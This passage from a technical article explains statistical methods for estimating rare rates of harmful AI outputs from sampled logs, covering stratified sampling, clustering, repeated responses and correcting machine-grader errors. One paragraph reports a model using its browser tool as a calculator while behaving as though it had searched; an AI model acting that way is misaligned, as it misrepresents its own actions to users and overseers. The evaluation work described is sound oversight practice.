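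With 50,000 graded turns, the limit is about 6 per 100,000, so a sample with no harmful turns is compatible with nearly 600 harmful turns in the week's log. The rule can also be used to choose a sample size. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 100,000 sampled conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of them.

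Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all 520 has a failure rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If its true rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have a 59% chance of refusing them all. Kaur points out that AdvBench is a curated set, so this result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment without an assumption connecting that rate to the rate on AdvBench.

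The strength of the evidence from a clean sample, one with no harmful outputs, depends on which rates are being compared. A clean sample of 50,000 is about 148 times as likely if the rate is 10 per 100,000 as if it is 20, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.6 times as likely if the rate is 1 per 100,000 as if it is 2.

### Detecting failures nobody has defined yet

Everything so far assumes the graders know what to look for. But a new model may misbehave in ways no existing definition covers, and an evaluator may want to say how common such a failure could be without the audit finding it.

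Williams and colleagues set a threshold for this before examining traffic from GPT-5.4. They planned to search the sample for types of misbehaviour outside their 20 categories, and assumed the audit would find any type that occurred at least ten times. They also assumed there were at most ten such types, and allowed a 5% total chance of missing any type above the threshold.

Dividing the 5% among ten types leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is the rate at which a type has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times in the sample, which corresponds to an expected count of 20. The sample contained about 700,000 turns, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000. If all ten types occur at or above this rate, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%, even if the types tend to occur together.

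The threshold is high mostly because discovery requires ten occurrences. If one were enough, the threshold would be 0.76 per 100,000. The limit on the number of types matters less, since allowing for 100 types would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000. Sample size matters most. With the 50,000 turns of the running example, the threshold would be 40 per 100,000, twice the rate of all harmful outputs combined.

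The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type. Because the sample was drawn at random, any type above the threshold very probably occurred in it at least ten times. It is an assumption that the audit would then have recognised the type. If the audit detected only half of the occurrences and needed ten detections to recognise a type, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000.

There is little evidence for the assumption. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour. Planting known failures in the sample at low rates and counting how many the auditors find would test the assumption more directly.

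### Several turns from the same user

Harmful turns often cluster. One user may try repeatedly to get instructions for a crime, and a conversation that has produced one harmful turn may keep producing them. Whether this clustering affects the standard error depends on how the evaluator drew the sample.

If the evaluator drew individual turns at random, the formula above needs no adjustment, because it depends on the number of harmful turns and not on who received them. Gregoire makes the same point about sampling trees in a forest, where the trees need not be independent of one another as long as the selections are.

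Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, showed that adjusting for clustering can make intervals less accurate when units are drawn at random. They simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters, with a treatment that helped in half the clusters and hurt in the other half, and drew 1% of the units at random. Ordinary 95% intervals for the average effect were accurate, but the adjusted intervals were far too wide, even though a check of the data would have suggested that the adjustment mattered.

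The situation changes if the evaluator draws users or conversations and grades all their turns. An evaluator might do this to estimate a rate per user, or because reading one conversation of ten turns takes less time than reading ten separate ones. The variance then grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of turns per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two turns in the same cluster. In Kaur's examples, with ρ at 0.1, 10 turns per cluster give a design effect of 1.9 and 25 turns give 3.4.

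Suppose the running example has 1 million users with ten turns each, and the evaluator draws 5,000 users and grades all 50,000 of their turns. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 6.3 to 8.7 per 100,000, and the sample is as precise as about 26,000 independent turns. In the worst case, the 2,000 harmful turns are all the turns of just 200 users. The correlation is then 1, the design effect is 10 and the standard error is 20 per 100,000, as large as the rate itself. A sample of 5,000 users contains one affected user on average, and 37% of samples contain none. An evaluator who drew one of those samples and treated its 50,000 turns as independent would report a rate below 6 per 100,000, when the true rate is 20. The rule of three has to use the number of users, which gives a limit of 60 affected users per 100,000 for a sample of 5,000.

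With equal-sized clusters, the evaluator can calculate the harmful share for each user and treat those 5,000 shares as the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that also works for unequal clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. But these corrections also rely on the normal approximation, so the adjusted interval is unreliable when only a handful of sampled users are affected.

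Grading one random turn from each randomly drawn conversation avoids the correlation between turns in the same conversation. But a turn in a long conversation is less likely to be selected than a turn in a short one, so the plain average is biased if length is related to harm. The evaluator has to weight the turns to correct for this.

### Several responses to the same prompt

An evaluator who regenerates responses to estimate expected harm can generate one or several for each sampled prompt. Let pᵢ be the elicitation probability of prompt i. With n prompts and k responses to each, and a sample that is a small part of the log,

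variance = (1/n) × (B + W/k)

B is the between-prompt part, the variance of the elicitation probabilities across the log. W is the within-prompt part, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the within-prompt part.

For a single response, the between-prompt variance B and the within-prompt variance W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate, so p determines their total but not how much each contributes. The correlation between two responses to the same prompt, ρ = B/(B + W), gives the between-prompt share. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), k responses to one prompt are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent responses for estimating p, where the denominator is the design effect.

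Two versions of the running example show how much the split matters. Both have an expected rate of 20 per 100,000. In the first, 4,000 prompts have an elicitation probability of 50%, and in the second, 200,000 prompts have a probability of 1%. All other prompts in each version have a probability of zero.

| | 4,000 prompts at 50% | 200,000 prompts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ | 0.50 | 0.01 |
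| Standard error, 50,000 prompts, 1 response each | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Standard error, 50,000 prompts, 5 responses each | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Standard error, 50,000 prompts, unlimited responses | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Standard error, 250,000 prompts, 1 response each | 2.8 | 2.8 |

All standard errors are per 100,000. For a given total number of responses, sampling one per prompt (such as one response to each of 250,000 prompts) always estimates the rate at least as precisely as sampling several per prompt (such as five responses to each of 50,000). Sampling several makes sense only if obtaining another prompt takes resources beyond those needed to generate a response.

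Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of responses for a fixed budget. If each prompt costs c and each response, including its grade, costs g, the budget pays for a number of prompts proportional to 1/(c + kg). Minimising (B + W/k)(c + kg) gives

best k = √((W/B) × (c/g))

Prompts from a log usually take almost no effort to obtain, so the best k is 1. They can take a lot of effort if someone has to review each one for privacy, or rebuild the files and tools that a coding agent was using. If a prompt takes as much effort as four responses, the best k is 2 in the first version of the example and about 20 in the second.

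The evaluator therefore needs to know ρ. When harms are rare, ρ is almost equal to the chance that a new response to a prompt will be harmful, given that the last one was. The evaluator can estimate this with little extra sampling by going back to the ten or so prompts that produced a harmful response and generating more responses to those alone. If about half of the new responses are harmful, ρ is about 0.5.

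Published measurements come from test prompts, not ordinary traffic, and they don't settle which version is more realistic. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times each at a temperature (randomness setting) of 1.0. The verdict changed between refusal, partial help and full compliance for 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model. Most requests got the same verdict every time, which suggests a high correlation between attempts at the same request, and some of the changes were errors by the AI judge. But five attempts are too few to detect small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful output only after 10,000 or more attempts. A log with a million such prompts could contain about 100 harmful responses, and a second attempt at any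 of those prompts would almost never be harmful.

On pass-or-fail coding problems, Zhou and colleagues measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between attempts at the same problem. For the median model, unlimited attempts per problem could narrow the interval by only 14%. Pooling five attempts per problem as though they were independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for the rate on new problems. For the rate on the same 99 problems, the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been, because pooling counted differences in difficulty as noise. Estimating the rate for a whole log from a sample of its prompts is like estimating the rate on new problems, so pooling would make that interval too narrow.

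Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variance, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the between-prompt variance. The estimate would also describe the model at a temperature that users never encounter.

When sampling several responses per prompt, the evaluator should count harmful responses, not prompts with at least one. In the example above, the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response in five attempts is 39 per 100,000 in the first version and 98 in the second, although the rate of harmful responses is 20 per 100,000 in both. Kaur found this ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal, with five responses sampled per prompt. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, which could be anywhere from 4 to 20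 out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

Comparing two models on the same prompts removes part of the between-prompt variance, because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares several versions of a model on 200 prompts, with eight responses from each version. To get this reduction in variance, the evaluator has to calculate the difference between two versions on each prompt, then take the standard error of the mean of those 200 differences.

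## Sampling risky prompts more often and weighting them back

In the running example, a simple random sample of 50,000 turns contains about ten harmful ones, so nearly all the grading effort goes to harmless responses. Many services already compute a risk score for every turn, an automatic prediction of harm that is imperfect but takes little compute. An evaluator can use it to sample risky turns at a higher rate, then weight each graded turn by the inverse of its inclusion probability.

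Rao (2011) writes in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* that statisticians who sampled at random before 1934 gave every unit the same chance of selection. In a paper that year, Neyman dropped this restriction and considered how to divide a sample among groups to get the most precise estimate.

### Dividing the log into strata

Suppose the 1% of turns with the highest risk scores contain 80% of the harm. The evaluator makes these 100,000 turns one stratum and the other 9.9 million a second, and draws a simple random sample from each. The estimate is the average of the two harmful shares, weighted by the size of the strata:

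estimate = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂

W₁ and W₂ are the strata's shares of the log (0.01 and 0.99), and p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the harmful shares among their graded turns. The two draws are independent, so their variances add:

variance = W₁²S₁²/n₁ + W₂²S₂²/n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of labels, and S is the standard deviation of the outcomes in a stratum, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a harmful share of p. (The formula and the figures below leave out the factor 1 − n/N, which makes little difference here.)

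Neyman allocation gives each stratum a number of labels n proportional to its relative size W times its standard deviation S. Zuev (2013), in *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation*, states the theorem that this allocation minimises the variance of the estimate for a fixed total number of labels. One more label in a stratum reduces the variance by about W²S²/n². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there would lower the variance, so at the optimum WS/n is the same in every stratum. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* adds that the rule assumes every label costs the same.

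| | High-risk stratum | Low-risk stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Harmful turns | 1,600 | 400 |
| Harmful share | 1.6% | 0.004% |
| Standard deviation | 0.125 | 0.0064 |
| Labels under Neyman allocation | 8,300 | 41,700 |
| Harmful turns expected in the sample | 133 | 1.7 |
| Turns that each graded turn represents | 12 | 237 |

The standard error falls from 6.3 to about 3.4 per 100,000, a 3.5-fold cut in variance. A simple random sample would need about 175,000 labels to reach the same standard error. Most labels still go to the low-risk stratum, because it is 99 times as large and accounts for 83% of the remaining variance.

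The evaluator has to guess the harmful shares in advance, perhaps from the previous week, but the guess can be rough:

| Labels in the high-risk stratum | Harmful turns expected in the whole sample | Standard error per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 4.0 |
| 4,000 | 66 | 3.5 |
| 8,300 | 135 | 3.4 |
| 25,000 | 401 | 4.1 |
| 40,000 | 640 | 6.3 |

The design in the first row samples both strata at the same rate. For a rare harm, this is hardly better than not stratifying, so the gain comes from the unequal rates. The design in the last row finds 64 times as many harmful turns as a simple random sample, but its estimate is no more precise. An evaluator who judges a design by the number of harmful turns it finds will therefore put too many labels in the high-risk stratum.

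### What a poor risk score costs

The stratified estimate is unbiased whether or not the score predicts harm. If the top 1% of scores held only 1% of the harm, the 8,300 labels there would be mostly wasted, and the standard error would be 6.9 per 100,000, compared with 6.3 under simple random sampling. The standard error would be about the same if the top 1% held no harm at all. Stratifying could therefore cut the variance by a factor of 3.5, at the risk of raising it by about a fifth.

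*ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes auditing outsourced fine-tuning by replaying selected training steps, shows the same drawback in a simulation. When manipulated steps left no trace in the training records, sampling suspicious-looking steps more heavily required more checks than uniform sampling did.

This protection depends on every turn having a known, non-zero chance of selection. An evaluator who graded only the high-risk stratum would estimate 16 per 100,000 and have no data on the other 4. Valliant describes how the US government's monthly natural gas report relied on a survey of about 220 large producers, which accounted for 85% to 90% of output, and on a model to estimate the small producers' output. In 2008 the large producers increased their output faster than the small ones, mostly because of shale gas. The model overestimated the small producers' output, so the totals for some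 states were too high, and industry analysts claimed that this had depressed market prices. A small random sample of the small producers could have revealed the error.

The same reasoning applies to turns that someone has already graded because of a complaint or a flag. *Toward design-based inference for data integration* (Čiginas, Burakauskaitė and Kim, 2026) treats such a collection as a stratum in which every unit is certain to be included, and draws the random sample only from the rest. This requires no assumption about how the units got into the collection. If reviewers had already confirmed 300 of the 2,000 harmful turns through complaints, those 300 would enter the estimate as an exact count, and a simple random sample of the remaining turns would have a standard error of 5.8 per 100,000 instead of 6.3. The evaluator has to fix the collection before drawing the sample and count both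 its harmless and its harmful turns.

A risk score also reflects the kinds of harm its developers knew about. A new kind of failure may occur mostly in turns the score rates as low-risk, and randomly sampling those turns gives the evaluator a chance of finding it.

### When the low-risk sample contains no harm

The standard error of 3.4 is an average over all possible samples, and individual samples can be misleading. The evaluator expects only 1.7 harmful turns among the 41,700 low-risk labels. Each harmful turn found there represents about 237 turns in the log, so it adds 2.4 per 100,000 to the estimate.

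In about 19% of samples, no harmful turn appears in the low-risk stratum. The usual formula then estimates that stratum's variance as zero, even though the stratum is the main source of error. If the high-risk sample contains 133 harmful turns, the evaluator would report an estimate of 16 with an interval of 13.3 to 18.7, which excludes the true rate of 20. Over all samples, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 85% of the time.

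Resampling methods do not fix this. Dobi and colleagues use the bootstrap, which redraws from the graded items many times and measures how much the estimate varies. That helps with very uneven weights, but if the low-risk sample contains no harmful turn, neither does any redraw from it. Valliant reports that intervals based on empirical likelihood, which assigns probabilities to the values in the sample, do better than normal-approximation intervals for rare characteristics, but they too can use only outcomes that the sample contains.

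Exact binomial intervals avoid the problem because their upper limit is positive even when the count is zero. The simplest way to use them is to calculate an exact 97.5% interval for each stratum, multiply its limits by the stratum's share of the log, and add the lower limits together and the upper limits together. Each stratum's interval misses its true rate in at most 2.5% of samples, so the combined interval misses the overall rate in at most 5%.

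A narrower interval combines the strata's errors as if they were standard errors. If u is the upper limit of a stratum's exact 95% interval,

upper limit = estimate + √(W₁²(u₁ − p̂₁)² + W₂²(u₂ − p̂₂)²)

and the lower limit follows in the same way. This interval has no guarantee, but in the running example it contains the true rate in about 98% of samples. The table compares the three for a sample with 133 harmful turns in the high-risk stratum, in harmful turns per 100,000.

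| Harmful low-risk turns found | Usual interval | Sum of exact intervals | Combined interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 to 18.7 | 13.1 to 29.8 | 13.4 to 25.2 |
| 1 | 13.0 to 23.8 | 13.1 to 34.5 | 14.9 to 29.6 |
| 2 | 13.6 to 27.9 | 13.5 to 38.7 | 15.8 to 33.5 |

For comparison, a simple random sample with ten harmful turns gives an exact interval of 9.6 to 36.8. Stratifying therefore improves the guaranteed upper limit much less than the standard errors suggest, although it improves the lower limit more than the upper one.

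Moving labels between the strata does little to fix this. Cutting the high-risk labels from 8,300 to 4,000 raises the expected number of harmful turns in the low-risk sample only from 1.7 to 1.9. The evaluator would have to grade about 124,000 low-risk turns to expect five harmful ones. Pooling four weeks of samples would also be enough, if a monthly rate is acceptable.

A minimum sampling rate limits how much a bad score can increase the variance. If the evaluator samples every turn at no less than half the rate of a simple random sample, no weight can be more than twice as large as in a simple random sample, and the variance can be at most about twice as large, however poor the score is. Neyman allocation meets this minimum in the running example because it samples the low-risk stratum at 84% of the simple random rate.

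The evaluator can also make a separate stratum of turns on which the score is likely to be useless, such as those in a language the classifier was never trained on. Suppose 100,000 such turns contain 200 of the 400 harmful turns in the low-risk stratum. Neyman allocation would give the new stratum about 3,600 labels, and the overall standard error would fall from 3.4 to 2.7 per 100,000. The sample from the remaining low-risk turns would contain less than one harmful turn on average, so the evaluator would still need exact intervals.

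### Drawing in proportion to a score

Instead of forming strata, the evaluator can give every turn its own chance of selection. Hansen and Hurwitz developed the basic method at the US Census Bureau in 1943. On each draw, turn i has probability qᵢ, and the same turn can come up more than once. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator divides each drawn outcome by its probability and averages over the n draws:

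estimated number of harmful turns = (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ/qᵢ

A single draw gives Yᵢ/qᵢ with probability qᵢ. Its average is therefore Σ qᵢ × Yᵢ/qᵢ, or Σ Yᵢ, which is the true number. Its variance is

variance = (1/n) × (Σ Yᵢ/qᵢ − T²)

where T is the true number of harmful turns and the sum runs over the whole log. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives the general form, and points out that the variance would be zero if the probabilities were exactly proportional to the outcomes. Nobody can arrange this, because it requires knowing the outcomes before sampling.

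The conversations in the six-turn log have 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 user messages, and turns D and F are harmful. Suppose the evaluator uses the number of messages as the score and draws one turn with probability proportional to it. D has a probability of 1/6 and gives an estimate of 6 harmful turns, F has a probability of 1/4 and gives an estimate of 4, and the other turns give 0. The average estimate is 1/6 × 6 + 1/4 × 4 = 2, which is the true number. The variance is 6, compared with 8 when every turn is equally likely to be drawn.

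If A and B were the harmful turns instead, each would be drawn with probability 1/12 and would give an estimate of 12 when drawn. The average estimate would still be 2, but the variance would be 20. The model-based estimate, which relied on the same assumption about length, was zero in that case.

Sampling each turn in proportion to its chance of harm is no more precise than sampling every turn equally. Let rᵢ be the chance that turn i is harmful and R the sum of these chances. The term Yᵢ/qᵢ in the variance formula is on average rᵢ/qᵢ. If qᵢ is rᵢ/R, every turn contributes R, and the N turns together contribute N × R. If every qᵢ is 1/N, turn i contributes rᵢ × N, and the total is again N × R. The 40,000 high-risk labels in the table above are an example of sampling in proportion to harm, since 80% of the labels go to the stratum with 80% of the harm.

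Čiginas and colleagues give the better rule, which comes from a 1982 result by Isaki and Fuller. The chance of selection should be proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome under the evaluator's model. For a rare harm, this standard deviation is nearly the square root of the chance of harm. The high-risk turns in the running example are about 400 times as likely to be harmful as the others, so Neyman allocation samples them about 20 times as often. If the evaluator's model is wrong, the design is no longer optimal, but the estimate is still valid.

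*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) compares several such rules for monitoring a classifier. With 100 labels, sampling in proportion to the square root of the score gave an error of 7.9, compared with 12.6 for the fourth root and 104 for stratified sampling.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest uses a method of this kind for its daily estimate of the share of views that go to violating images. An evaluator of a language model's outputs faces the same sampling problem. Dobi and colleagues give each item the weight

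w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the item's number of views that day and s is its risk score. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and both are 1 in production. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. An item with no score gets a stand-in value such as the day's median, so new content can still enter the sample.

The software uses weighted reservoir sampling, which gives each item a random key and keeps the items with the smallest keys. Each key is −log(U)/w, where U is a random number between 0 and 1 and w is the item's weight. Doubling an item's weight halves its average key, which makes the item more likely to be kept. If the largest key kept is τ, an item's inclusion probability is approximately 1 − exp(−wτ).

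The estimate is a ratio. Its numerator estimates the views of violating items and its denominator estimates all views:

estimate = Σ(CY/q) / Σ(C/q)

Y is 1 for a violating item, and q, the item's probability of selection on one draw, is proportional to w. With both exponents at 1, C/q is proportional to 1/(s + ε), so the number of views cancels and each item's weight in the estimate depends only on its score. A ratio of two estimates has a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. By storing how many views each sampled item had in each country or part of the site, Pinterest can use the same sample to estimate rates within those segments.

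Over a year of daily runs, Dobi and colleagues compared this design with sampling by views alone, using the same number of labels. This design raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6.0 in one policy area, 11.4 in a second and 10.8 in a third. These factors don't measure the gain in precision, which can be much smaller. In the running example, Neyman allocation finds 13 times as many harmful turns but cuts the variance only by a factor of 3.5.

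The detectable changes are more informative about precision. Pinterest compares the average of seven daily estimates with the average of another seven. If the daily errors are independent with standard error σ, the smallest change it has an 80% chance of detecting is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/7) × σ

| Policy area | Labels per day | Detectable change, relative to the area's average rate |
|---|---|---|
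| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

A detectable change of 6% implies a daily standard error of about 4% of the rate. A simple random sample would need about 620 violating items a day to match this. The stratified design in the running example, with 50,000 labels a week, could detect only week-to-week changes of about two-thirds or more. Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the design and how much to violations being more common.

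Dobi and colleagues call the formula a best-case planning rule because errors on neighbouring days may be correlated. In many policy areas, daily movements also come less from sampling error than from inconsistent labelling and changes in the mix of topics. Extra labels do not remove these last two causes.

When Pinterest updates its risk scores, it runs the measurement with both the old and new scores, and sometimes with none. The estimates should agree within their statistical uncertainty, and only the width of the intervals should change much. A disagreement would suggest an error in the recorded probabilities or a group of items missing from the sample. The check cannot detect labelling mistakes, because they affect every estimate.

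For a new policy, Dobi and colleagues run a pilot with γ at 0 and at 1, then raise γ only until the sample contains enough violating items. In their simulations, precision fell sharply above a γ of about 2. This fits the two-strata result, where putting 40,000 labels on the high-risk turns cancelled the whole gain.

### Why effective sample size can mislead

Pinterest's dashboards also show an effective sample size, from a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

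effective sample size = (Σa)² / Σa²

Here a is the weight of a sampled item. The formula is meant to give the number of equally weighted labels that would be as precise as the weighted sample. This number equals the actual sample size when the weights are equal and is always smaller when they are unequal.

Kish's formula for effective sample size gives the right answer only if the weights are unrelated to the outcome. In the running example, it gives Neyman allocation an effective sample size of about 42,500, 15% below the 50,000 labels. But the sample's standard error equals that of 175,000 randomly chosen turns. Nearly all the harmful turns found have a small weight, so they add little variance. The formula counts the unequal weights as a loss and does not account for this.

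Dobi and colleagues' simulation has the same property. Violating items make up 0.5% of its population and have an average risk score of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the rest. Under these settings, sampling by views times score reduces Kish's effective sample size to about 38% of the number of labels, but it also cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 3.6 relative to sampling by views alone.

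This matters because Pinterest's workflow requires a minimum effective sample size, calculated from the target interval width. For the running example, that calculation would predict an interval about twice as wide as the real one, so an evaluator might reject a good design. A better measure divides the variance expected from a simple random sample of the same size by the estimated variance of the weighted sample. But it is also unreliable if the low-risk sample contains no harm, because the estimated variance is then too small.

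### Basu's elephants

The best-known criticism of inverse-probability weighting is a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu, *The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971). A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one. Three years earlier, an elephant called Sambo had the average weight of the herd, and the trainer thinks this is still true. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50.

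The circus statistician objects that this isn't a random sample. They agree on a plan that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900. The draw selects Sambo, and the owner wants to multiply Sambo's weight by 50. But the statistician insists on the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, which is Sambo's weight times 100/99. If the draw had selected Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

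Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200 tonnes. The estimate is then 4.04 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 19,600 tonnes with probability 0.01. Its expected value is exactly 200 tonnes, but, as *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out, it is far from the truth in every possible sample.

Statisticians who favour design-based estimates have a good answer. The probabilities in the story have almost nothing to do with the elephants' weights, and the method is precise only when the two are roughly proportional. The records of old weights would have supported a much better design. The owner could also have used a better estimator. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, describe the reply by the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, who proposed using the old weights in a ratio:

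estimate = total of the old weights × Σ(new weight/π) / Σ(old weight/π)

With one elephant in the sample, its inclusion probability π cancels. If the herd weighed 200 tonnes three years ago and Jumbo has grown from 6 tonnes to 6.3, the estimate for the herd is now 210 tonnes. The ratio estimate is slightly biased in general, but design-based statisticians accept that. Rao quotes Hansen, Madow and Tepping, who observed in 1983 that insisting on exact unbiasedness often leads to much larger errors than necessary.

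The ratio does not help an evaluator who makes the statistician's mistake with rare harms, because the evaluator already knows exactly how many turns are in each stratum. Suppose the evaluator puts 49,000 labels in the high-risk stratum and 1,000 in the low-risk one. Each low-risk label then represents 9,900 turns. About 96% of samples contain no harmful low-risk turn and give an estimate near 16 per 100,000. Nearly all of the other 4% contain one and give an estimate near 115. The estimates average 20, but hardly any sample gives one close to that.

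*Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* offers another remedy, replacing very small inclusion probabilities with larger ones when calculating the estimate. This reduces the average squared error by limiting the largest weights. In a harm audit, however, only harmful turns add to the total, so shrinking their weights always lowers the estimate. The evaluator would avoid an occasional gross overestimate but consistently underestimate harm. It is safer to avoid such small probabilities when designing the sample. Under Neyman allocation, one harmful low-risk turn raises the estimate by 2.4 per 100,000 instead of 99.

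## When the machine grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that every sampled turn gets the right grade. Few evaluators have people read 50,000 turns. Most use a machine grader, which is an AI model or classifier that labels each response as harmful or not. Random selection protects against an unrepresentative sample but not against wrong labels. The share of sampled turns that the grader flags is an unbiased estimate of the share it would flag across all turns, which can be far from the share that are harmful.

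### False positives when harm is rare

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is 100% minus the specificity. Measuring these rates requires gold labels, which the evaluator treats as the truth and which usually come from trained people.

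Suppose the grader in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. If it grades the whole log, the expected counts are:

| | Harmful turns | Harmless turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,998 | 11,798 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,988,002 | 9,988,202 |
| Total | 2,000 | 9,998,000 | 10,000,000 |

The grader flags about 118 turns per 100,000 as harmful, nearly six times the true rate of 20, and only about 15% of its flags are correct. A random sample of 50,000 turns would contain about 59 flags, giving an exact 95% interval of roughly 90 to 152 per 100,000. A larger sample wouldn't correct the estimate, because even grading the whole log would remove only the sampling error and still give about 118.

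For a rare harm, the relative error in the estimated rate is roughly the false-positive rate divided by the true rate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items violate a policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum. Published rates of harm for chatbots can be just as low. In Anthropic's disempowerment study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a false-positive rate of 0.05% would account for more than half of the conversations flagged for severe reality distortion.

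False positives can also hide real changes in the rate, or make it appear to change when it hasn't. If the true rate in the running example fell by half, the reported rate would fall only from 118 to 109 per 100,000. If an update to the grader raised its false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12%, the reported rate would rise to 138, slightly higher than if the number of harmful turns had doubled and the grader had stayed the same. When the estimate rises unexpectedly at Pinterest, staff don't trust the rise until they have rerun the labelling on the same items and experts have checked the flagged items that most influence the estimate. Dobi and colleagues add that false positives there are rarely innocuous and are mostly borderline material, so an inflated figure still gives some information about what users see, though it doesn't measure how often the policy was broken.

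### Error rates of existing graders

A specificity of 99.9% is far better than graders achieve on difficult material. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety graders on about 35,000 responses to Chinese prompts that disguised a harmful request. The graders caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe responses and flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones. The grader that flagged the fewest safe responses also caught the fewest unsafe ones. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), 20 language models judged conversations with AI companions and flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless ones.

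Neither set of figures applies directly to ordinary traffic, where most turns have nothing to do with harm and are easy to grade. The Chinese test used only risky prompts. But its results show how a threshold that suits a test can be a poor choice for ordinary traffic. One grader, Qwen3Guard, has a middle category for disputed cases. Counting these as unsafe raised its sensitivity from 45% to 60% and its false-positive rate from 7% to 15%. That may be a reasonable trade in a test where a fifth of the responses are unsafe, but in the running example the same change in error rates would add about 3 correct flags and 8,000 wrong ones per 100,000 turns.

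### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can work back from the reported rate to the true one. Let p be the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Harmful turns make up a share p of the log, and the grader flags a share Se of them. Harmless turns make up the remaining 1 − p, and the grader flags a share 1 − Sp of those. So

reported rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

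Solving for p gives

p = (reported rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the reported rate, then scales up the remainder, mainly to allow for harmful turns the grader missed. In the running example, the remainder is 118 − 100 = 18 per 100,000, and dividing by 0.899 gives the true rate of 20 per 100,000.

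The error rates themselves usually come from a calibration set, a collection of responses with both gold labels and machine grades. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

variance = [t(1 − t)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here t is the reported rate, n is the number of machine-graded turns, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the calibration set. The three terms in the brackets come, in order, from the sample of turns, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity.

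In simulations of the method, a grader marked answers as correct or incorrect with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Each run had 1,000 machine-graded answers and 200 calibration answers, and the true share of correct answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Over 10,000 runs at each setting, ordinary 95% intervals around the reported rate almost never contained the true share, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled out. Intervals based on the correction contained it about 95% of the time.

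Lee and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. They had GPT-4.1-mini grade the same pairs, used a random 10% of the human votes for calibration, and repeated this 100 times. The correction brought the average error in the win rate close to zero for all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

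An interval can therefore have the right coverage and still be too wide to be of much use for a rare harm. In the simulated setup, when the true rate is 5%, the variance formula gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the grader's specificity.

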